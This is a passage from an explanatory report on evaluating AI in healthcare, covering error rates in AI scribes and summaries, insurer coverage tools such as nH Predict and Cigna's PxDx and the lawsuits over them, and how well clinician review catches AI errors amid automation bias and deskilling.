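Yesil Science also objects that the tool used an average of just 5.8% of the available notes, which it calls cherry-picking. That is a reason to look for omissions, but it doesn't show that 94% of the information was missing, because earlier research cited by Fox and colleagues found that 54% to 78% of the content in hospital notes was duplicated. Counting the important facts missing from each summary would be a better test.

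More worryingly, when the tool summarised the same patient again, only 38% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. A clinician could therefore check one summary and find it accurate, while a colleague who opens the same chart later gets a different one. Hospitals should generate several summaries from each test chart.

### Why the four rates are not comparable

| Test | Who looked for errors | What they counted | Result |
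|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors per note, plus a senior clinician | Sentences | 1.47% hallucinated in notes, 3.45% omitted from transcripts |
| Fox and colleagues | AI models, with doctors checking a sample | Notes | 31% had at least one confirmed error |
| Stanford | Physicians using the tool | Summaries | 25% had omissions, 20% inaccuracies, 2% hallucinations |
| Mount Sinai | An automatic detector | Separate facts | 11.79% flagged as hallucinations |

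Converting the rates to the same unit would not make them comparable. Stanford's physicians found hallucinations in 2 of 100 summaries, while the Mount Sinai detector flagged about seven facts in each summary. The Epic tool may well be less accurate, but software that checks 60 facts one by one will also find things that a physician reading the page would pass over. Stanford's physicians also counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations, while the Mount Sinai detector may have combined them.

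Asgari's and Fox's teams used many of the same consultations but got very different results for omissions. The doctors in Asgari's study found an average of 3.8 per note, whereas Fox's team confirmed an omission in only 15% of notes. Better software may explain some of the difference. But Fox's team also told its AI models to reject any error they could reasonably refute, and omissions are easy to dismiss as unimportant.

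Fox and colleagues measured how much an AI reviewer's instructions affected its findings. They had the same AI model review 1,295 possible errors from 115 notes twice. The model confirmed 9% of the errors under strict instructions to refute whatever it could, and 79% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 28% to 97%. A second AI model given the strict instructions found errors in 55% of the notes.

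The definitions people use can have a similar effect. Researchers at one documentation company cut the share of flagged content in the same notes from 35% to 9% by accepting reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. A comparison between two vendors is therefore fair only if the same people mark both products' notes on the same consultations under the same rules.

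### Errors that patients notice

Patients know what they said, so they sometimes find errors that staff missed. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, began its research after patients reported that scribes had put errors in their records. It commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and separately collected 44 personal accounts.

One patient, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. The Next Web described a test result that read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating around nerves. The scribe dropped "null", so the note suggested there was damage. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A patient with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the notes did not match what they had meant to say. One person, however, found a clinic letter more accurate than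 earlier ones.

These accounts can't show how common errors are, because people chose whether to send them in. To report a scribe's error, patients also have to know that a scribe was used and read the note. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used, though many of their appointments may not have involved one. A hospital could learn more from patients by inviting a random sample to read their notes soon after the visit and report any errors. In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the text.

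### Workload benefits and safety

Clinicians have good reasons to want these tools. A discharge summary can take 15 to 30 minutes to write, and Stanford (2026) reported that physicians' burnout scores fell during its pilot. But the time savings were small and could have been due to chance. The pilot had 11 physicians, and these accounts mention no comparison group, so it is also hard to know how much of the fall in burnout the tool caused.

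The figures for scribes are larger. An evaluation of more than 17,000 NHS encounters found that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, while appointments became 8.2% shorter. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, accept those numbers but question whether they measure what matters, arguing that doctors may lose some of the thinking they do while writing a note.

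In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, 80% of GPs using scribes said they spent less time on documentation, and 55% rated the notes as better than their usual ones. But 32% saw errors often or always, including 14% who described errors with significant or critical implications. Most of the scribe users had the same product, Heidi Health, so the results may not apply to other scribes.

Studies that measure workload well often lack good measures of safety. Fox and colleagues cite a randomised trial, with 48,349 visits in the groups using scribes, that used a physician survey to assess errors but did not include an examination of the notes. A review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only one that analysed the risk to patients. Stanford's pilot did better by making potential harm its main outcome, but this was a physician's judgment about the text and does not measure how many patients an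 error would have hurt.

It is also unclear whether AI notes are safer than doctors' notes. Asgari and colleagues found slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions in clinicians' notes than in AI notes. In another study, cited by Fox and colleagues, 30 raters compared notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people without knowing who had written them, and scored the AI notes lower on every measure. That result needs some caution because the study used a version of PDQI-9, the scale that showed poor agreement in emergency notes.

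A hospital can compare AI summaries with physicians' summaries itself. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 physicians reviewed AI and human summaries of the same 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which, and two physicians graded each summary for errors and possible harm. A hospital that also timed how long each summary took to write and correct would learn about workload and safety from the same patients. It needs both measurements because a tool can do better on one and worse on the other. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), AI drafts needed less editing than physicians' drafts to approach the same quality standard, but they contained more invented statements.

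## Checking tools that decide coverage and billing

An administrative tool can harm patients without giving any medical advice, because it can influence what their insurer pays for. The insurer may refuse to pay for care, stop paying too early, or approve care too late. Patients and families suing UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, describe all three in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024).

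UnitedHealth stopped covering Carol Clemens's stay in a nursing facility in January 2024, when she could say only a few words and could not walk unaided. She went home, fell three days later, and was soon in hospital with a severe brain bleed. The insurer refused to pay for a rehabilitation or nursing facility after Darlene Buckner's open-heart surgery. She won an appeal within a day, but she had already gone home and needed a new referral, so she waited four more days for admission. Gene Lokken's family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year after his coverage ended. These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and no court has ruled on them.

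### From a predicted stay to a denial

The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients to estimate how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility. All the plaintiffs had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

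UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how staff use the estimate:

1. A patient moves from hospital to a nursing facility, and nH Predict estimates a stay of, say, 17 days.
2. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose a date for the next coverage review.
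3. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records. The coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a naviHealth physician, but cannot deny coverage.
4. The physician decides whether the patient still meets Medicare's criteria, such as needing skilled nursing or therapy every day.
5. If the physician decides against the patient, a notice tells the patient when coverage will end. The patient can leave, pay for the care, or appeal to an independent reviewer.

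In this account, the prediction influences when a patient's need for care is reviewed, but a physician decides whether the patient still needs it. The plaintiffs allege that the prediction in effect determines that decision too. They say naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired those who did not. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. Staff could hardly meet that target for each patient without treating the prediction as the discharge date. They would have much more room for judgment if the target applied to the average of many patients, because long stays could offset short ones.

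The prediction could also be a poor guide to what patients need. Some earlier patients may have left a facility because their insurer stopped paying, not because they had recovered. If the database counts both kinds of departure as completed stays, the tool will learn to predict when coverage ends. Outsiders cannot check this without access to the data.

### The lawsuit in late 2026

UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that the lawsuit "has no merit". In its 2026 filing, it says that only physicians deny coverage and that they do not rely on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023. If so, nH Predict played no part in the decision to refuse Buckner coverage that November, but it could still have influenced reviews of stays already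 under way, such as Clemens's.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but it can't show that nH Predict caused the increase, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims concern whether the company broke a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's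 AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules.

The plaintiffs' next major step is to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a December 31 deadline for that request and called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. The September *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates, so the timetable has probably slipped. Georgetown Law's list of filings, which runs to September 18, 2026, shows no ruling on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise.

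### The alleged 90% error rate

The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has a 90% error rate. They base this on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They allege that reversal rate "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove.

Even if the 90% figure is correct, it does not measure nH Predict's accuracy. The tool estimates a number of days, and the figure leaves out every patient who never received a denial. A reversal also may not show that the denial was wrong. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay when a case reaches a judge. Some plaintiffs also lost their appeals, including Clemens, against whom independent reviewers ruled three times. These losses are weak evidence against the 90% figure because people who win their appeals have less reason to sue.

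A bigger problem is that few patients appeal. The plaintiffs put the share at 0.2%, but that number comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and that more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. About 2.8 million denials therefore went unchallenged.

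Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and reviewers reverse 90. Assume for simplicity that the reviewers are always right. If all 900 unchallenged denials were correct, only 90 of the 1,000 were wrong, or 9%. If all 900 were wrong, the error rate was 99%. More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials, reviewers reverse a share *r* of those appeals, and a share *u* of the unchallenged denials are wrong, then:

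true error rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Appeals data give *a* and *r* but not *u*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows how much this matters.

| Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals that succeed | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 45% | 95% |

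The true rate is probably below 90%, because patients and their doctors are more likely to appeal a denial that looks clearly wrong. But it could be higher if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them.

### An audit that would settle it

An auditor could measure the error rate directly from a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. Two clinicians who do not work for the insurer would read each patient's record as it stood on the day of the denial and apply Medicare's criteria. They would not see the tool's prediction, the insurer's decision or the result of any appeal. A third clinician would settle disagreements. The auditor should mix in some approved stays so that the reviewers cannot assume every case is a denial.

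The sample would not have to be very large. If the reviewers judged 120 of 400 denials to be wrong, the error rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 35%, which would rule out an error rate of 90%.

This audit would show how often the insurer was wrong, but not how much nH Predict contributed. To find that out, naviHealth could hide the estimate from a randomly chosen half of its coordinators, then compare denials, readmissions and lengths of stay between the two groups.

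UnitedHealth has produced or offered a sample of patients' administrative records in the lawsuit, which could be used for an audit if the sample is random. But the court has excluded the question of whether patients were entitled to more care, so the case could end with a ruling on who made the decisions but not on how many were wrong.

### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

A physician's signature on a denial does not show that the physician read the file. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", a system that the insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx, which is much simpler than nH Predict, uses a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers each test or treatment acceptable. If a claim's diagnosis does not match, the software marks the claim for denial. Former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches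 without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took 10 seconds.

Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of physicians' time, while spending one minute on each claim would have taken 5,000 hours.

The savings depended on that speed. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a doctor review the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Reviewing those claims the ordinary way would have cost more than paying them.

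Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot deny anyone care, because the review happens after the test. That last point is fair, but a patient left with an unexpected bill may skip the next test. In its answer to a class action in California, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary.

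The speed of the denials does not prove that they were wrong, either. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, said it identified claims that the company had a right to refuse. A good list could be right most of the time, but Cigna would need to read a random sample of the denied patients' files to know whether its list was. Cigna could not rely on appeals to reveal mistakes, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

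One patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, did appeal after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor outside the company read the file and found that the test had been justified.

The California court has dismissed some claims against Cigna and let others proceed. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to request class certification. They also said a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

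Hospitals can also contribute to wrongful denials of this kind. Cigna says PxDx automatically approves claims that arrive with the correct diagnosis codes. If a hospital's AI coding tool leaves out the diagnosis that justified a test, the insurer's software may reject the claim, possibly without anyone at either organisation having checked the claim against the chart. A hospital can look for such errors by having a medical coder compare a random sample of denied claims with patients' records. The sample should include paid claims too, because a code that exaggerates a patient's illness is more likely to lead to payment than denial.

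### Rules that require a clinician

Several US rules now limit what software may do in coverage decisions.

| Rule | In force | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Stricter coverage rules since January 2024 | A physician or other qualified professional must review a denial based on medical necessity, and the decision must reflect the patient's own circumstances. |
| California's SB 1120 | January 2025 | Only a physician or other qualified professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. |
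| Texas's SB 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make a denial, even in part. |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | July 2026 | A clinician must review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment. |

In a February 2024 memo, the federal agency that runs Medicare told insurers they may use tools like nH Predict to predict a length of stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. They must first reassess the patient. UnitedHealth says its physicians already do this, so the dispute is about whether they do so in practice.

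State laws cover fewer patients than their wording suggests. Federal law generally overrides them for Medicare Advantage and exempts many large employers' self-funded plans from state insurance rules. SB 1120 would therefore not have helped most of the people suing UnitedHealth, even if they had all lived in California. For the plans it does govern, however, SB 1120 covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that a matching list isn't AI.

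There is little public evidence so far on whether the newer laws have reduced wrongful denials. Experience with the older ones is not encouraging. Many states already required a company doctor to review medical denials when Cigna introduced PxDx, and a former executive said the company's lawyers approved the system. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law, but it based that response on a reporter's description rather than its own inspection.

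Regulators could learn more from insurers' computer logs than from physicians' signatures on denials. The logs can show whether the physician opened the patient's record, how long it stayed open, and how often the physician overruled the software's recommendation. A physician who takes a second per case cannot have reviewed each one individually. Ten minutes with the file open is better, but the physician may still defer to the software (automation bias). Regulators would therefore also need independent clinicians to re-read a random sample of the denials.

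## Making clinician review catch errors

A clinician's signature on an AI-written note doesn't show how many of its mistakes the clinician found, though hospitals and vendors often answer concerns about AI errors by saying that a clinician reads and signs every note. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that the clinician is responsible for mistakes in a signed note, whoever or whatever wrote it.

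Editing records give only a hint of how well clinicians catch errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes. The vendor had editing data for 960 notes, of which physicians left 14.9% unchanged. One physician changed 1.9% of the AI's words on average, while another changed 69.3%. The physicians also rated 356 notes and judged 94.7% of them free of significant errors, so many of the unchanged notes may have needed no changes. Planting known errors gives a much better measure of how many errors clinicians miss.

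### Planted errors

Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply, and asked them to edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of these on average, and each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20. Only one physician corrected all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

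Reviewers seem to do better when finding errors is their whole task. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave three clinicians AI summaries with the source documents and asked them to mark important omissions. Unaided, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took 11.4 minutes per review. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists checking radiology reports logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. Some of the errors they logged may not be the planted ones, but they logged only three in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

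Review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation tools, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A hospital should not assume the same for an AI scribe, because a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, while a misheard word often makes a sentence nonsensical. At NYU Langone Health in New York, residents edited AI-drafted hospital summaries less even though these contained more errors, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

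### The errors that review leaves behind

Suppose clinicians review *N* notes, a share *p* of the notes contain one harmful error each, and the clinicians catch a share *s* of those errors. Then *Np*(1 − *s*) errors remain. If 3% of 1,000 notes contain a harmful error, there are 30 errors to find.

| Share caught | Errors caught | Errors left | Frequency after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 1 note in 333 |
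| 60% | 18 | 12 | 1 note in 83 |
| 30% | 9 | 21 | 1 note in 48 |

The physicians in Biro's study, who caught a third of the faulty drafts, would be close to the bottom row. At a hospital that produces 1,000 notes a day, they would leave about 20 potentially harmful errors in the records daily. Many of these would hurt nobody, because a later reader would spot the mistake or never act on it.

A more accurate tool does not necessarily make the signed notes safer. Suppose an update halves the harmful errors from 30 to 15. If clinicians see fewer mistakes, relax, and catch 20% instead of 60%, 12 errors remain, the same number as before the update. Catch rates may also be lower on the ward than in experiments if errors are rarer there. More than a fifth of Biro's drafts contained planted errors, whereas at a rate of 3 harmful errors per 100 notes, a clinician reads about 33 notes for each one.

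### What review costs in time

*For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, a doctor who would take six minutes to write the note from scratch saves 90 seconds, while one who would take four minutes loses 30 seconds.

AI scribes can save so little measured time that extra checking cancels out the saving. *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026), an opinion piece in The American Bazaar, cites one study that found about 23 seconds saved per patient with one platform, and another study that found no measurable saving. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial of two scribes that also had mixed results. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and saves 23 seconds on each gains nearly eight minutes. If the hospital asks for one more minute of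 checking per note, the doctor finishes about 12 minutes later than without the scribe.

Longer documents leave more time for review. A discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, so a check of 11.4 minutes, the average in the study by Bedi and colleagues, would still save about 4 to 19 minutes. But the clinicians in that study missed half of the omissions at that pace. A physician who knows the patient would probably be faster and might find more.

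AI-drafted replies to patient messages have the least convincing record. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts, and that time savings were inconsistent. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations concluded that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work (Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026)).

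A hospital should measure time and errors in the same clinicians during the same weeks. If a vendor measures time savings among clinicians who skim the AI's output and error rates among clinicians who check it carefully, a buyer is unlikely to get both results.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it contradicts one's own evidence, or to stop looking once the machine has given an answer. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known medical experiment on it, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

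| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used no real AI system, put no patient at risk, and gave wrong suggestions far more often than tools in clinical use do. It shows that even experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they do so at work. Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

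Software can also mislead clinicians when it flags nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result matters for any tool that marks suspicious areas, because readers may treat an unmarked area as already checked.

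Chatbots have a similar effect on diagnosis. In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

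Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points if performance on the others was unaffected. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants chose to consult the chatbot.

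A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it. The AI's influence therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, which could have been due to chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the physician listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%, and consultations took 10.7% longer. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

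Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI.

Alert fatigue produces the opposite mistake, which is dismissing correct alerts. The sepsis model tested at Tufts would have flagged about six patients without sepsis for every patient with it. A nurse who has responded to many false alerts may be slow to respond to a correct one. Telling staff to be more sceptical of AI could make them dismiss even more correct alerts, so hospitals also have to reduce the number of false ones.

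### Deskilling

Regular use of AI might also make clinicians worse at the task without it, which is called deskilling. The most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four colonoscopy centres in Poland. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

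Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that overreliance on AI might explain part of the decline. The study compared two periods, so differences in patients or season could also have contributed. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. The endoscopists found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second, but these numbers are too small to mean much.

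In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised endoscopists' adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8% while they were using it. The possible loss of skill matters most when the software is unavailable, or when a hospital relies on clinicians to notice what the software has missed. AHRQ points out that early autopilots also led pilots to miss warnings and lose manual skill, and that aviation reduced these problems through redesign and training. A hospital could check for deskilling by having clinicians do some cases without AI and tracking the results.

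### What improves review

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested an obvious remedy, having clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer, in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult cases. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion. The gap between 85% and 82% could have been due to chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

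Judging first showed no advantage in this trial, but the AI was usually right, and an independent judgment should matter most when the AI is wrong. The researchers also saw signs that the model's supposedly independent opinion followed the physician's answer when the model could see it. Hospitals that have physicians judge first should hide the physician's answer from the model, and the model's from the physician, until both are final.

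Judging first also records what the physician thought without help, so a hospital can count how many answers the AI improved or made worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, made this comparison with 46 physicians and 736 answers to dermatology questions. After seeing the answer from a research tool called CORA, with its sources, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

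Source links helped these physicians recognise good advice, but could also make bad advice more persuasive. When the physicians had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. These are small numbers, and the researchers did not randomise which answers had convincing sources. For AI notes, linking each sentence to the transcript should make hallucinations quicker to check, but it can't reveal omissions, because missing information has no sentence to link from.

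Explanations have a weaker record. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. Warnings about specific answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the chatbot's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light showing each recommendation's likely reliability. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

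A hospital can measure how well its own review works by planting errors in notes and counting how many reviewers catch, though none of these studies tested whether planting errors makes clinicians more careful. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted errors, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. Thirty errors are therefore enough to distinguish good review from very poor review. To keep planted errors out of patients' records, the hospital must either use copies of notes or remove every planted error before the note is filed.

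The evidence that protected time helps reviewers catch errors is indirect. In one study, radiologists with no other task found most of the planted errors. In another, physicians answering messages missed most of the planted errors, but the studies also differed in the errors, the documents and the reviewers' expertise. A hospital could test protected time by giving half its reviewers an extra two minutes per note and comparing how many planted errors each group finds.

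General training does not seem to be enough. The physicians in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of it, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial of medical students in which cognitive forcing, a technique meant to make people stop and reconsider a diagnosis, did not reduce errors. AHRQ recommends teaching staff the known limitations of each tool, which could include showing doctors that their AI scribe has invented examination findings after telephone calls. This seems sensible, but these studies did not test it.

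Clinicians also need the authority to override the tool, though having it does not guarantee better decisions. If managers punish staff for departing from the tool's output, as the plaintiffs allege happened at naviHealth, even a reviewer who spots an error may let it through.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

On some diagnostic tests, AI alone has done better than physicians using it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues report a score for AI alone of 87% in their main results and 90% in their abstract, though its lead over physicians using it was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial on managing patients' care, in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but physicians using it again did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

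Chanda and colleagues found that CORA was right on 644 of 736 answers (87.5%), while the physicians using it were right on 608 (82.6%). The physicians kept 31 correct answers when CORA was wrong, but gave 67 wrong answers when CORA was right. They would have scored nearly five percentage points higher by accepting its answer every time. CORA used Llama 4, and GPT-5 was considerably more accurate with the same system on questions from recent case reports, so the gap could be wider with a stronger model.

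Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and clinicians correct half of its 100 errors. Their review still makes the results worse if they also change more than 50 of the 900 correct answers (5.6%) to wrong ones. If the AI is right in 990 cases and clinicians again correct half of its errors, that limit falls to five correct answers (0.5%). Clinicians therefore have to be more selective about overriding a more accurate AI.

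These trials used written cases or exam questions, which supplied the facts a physician would normally have to gather. In practice, a doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week or looks much worse than yesterday, even if the chart does not say so. A doctor reviewing a scribe's note also heard the consultation. Human review should help most when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks. When both have only the same text, a hospital should test whether clinicians' overrides improve the results before requiring a clinician to approve every answer.

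### Choosing what to review closely

Review also works better when clinicians and the AI make different mistakes, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues. If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and a clinician in 20%, both are wrong in only 2% if their errors are independent. If the clinician is wrong in every case the AI gets wrong, both are wrong in 10%, and the clinician can't catch any of the AI's mistakes. In the CORA study, physicians working alone were wrong more often on the questions CORA got wrong (48%) than on those it answered correctly (27%).

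A hospital can measure how much the AI's errors overlap with clinicians' errors by having both judge the same sample of cases separately. It can then concentrate review on the kinds of cases that the AI tends to get wrong and clinicians tend to get right.

Targeting can also make better use of limited time. Suppose 1,000 notes contain 30 harmful errors. Spending one minute on each note takes nearly 17 hours, and clinicians who catch 30% of the errors find nine. In the same time, they could spend five minutes on each of 200 notes. If they catch 60% of the errors in those notes, targeting finds more errors as long as the 200 notes contain more than half of the 30. Clinicians would find about 13 errors if those notes contained 21, but only about seven if they contained 12, which is fewer than they would find by looking quickly at every note.

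The strongest evidence for targeting clinician review comes from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, AI risk scores helped decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, which suggests that radiologists did not miss more cancers by reading less. Some screening tools need even less review. In a trial of 900 people, one for diabetic eye disease met its targets without a specialist checking each result, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

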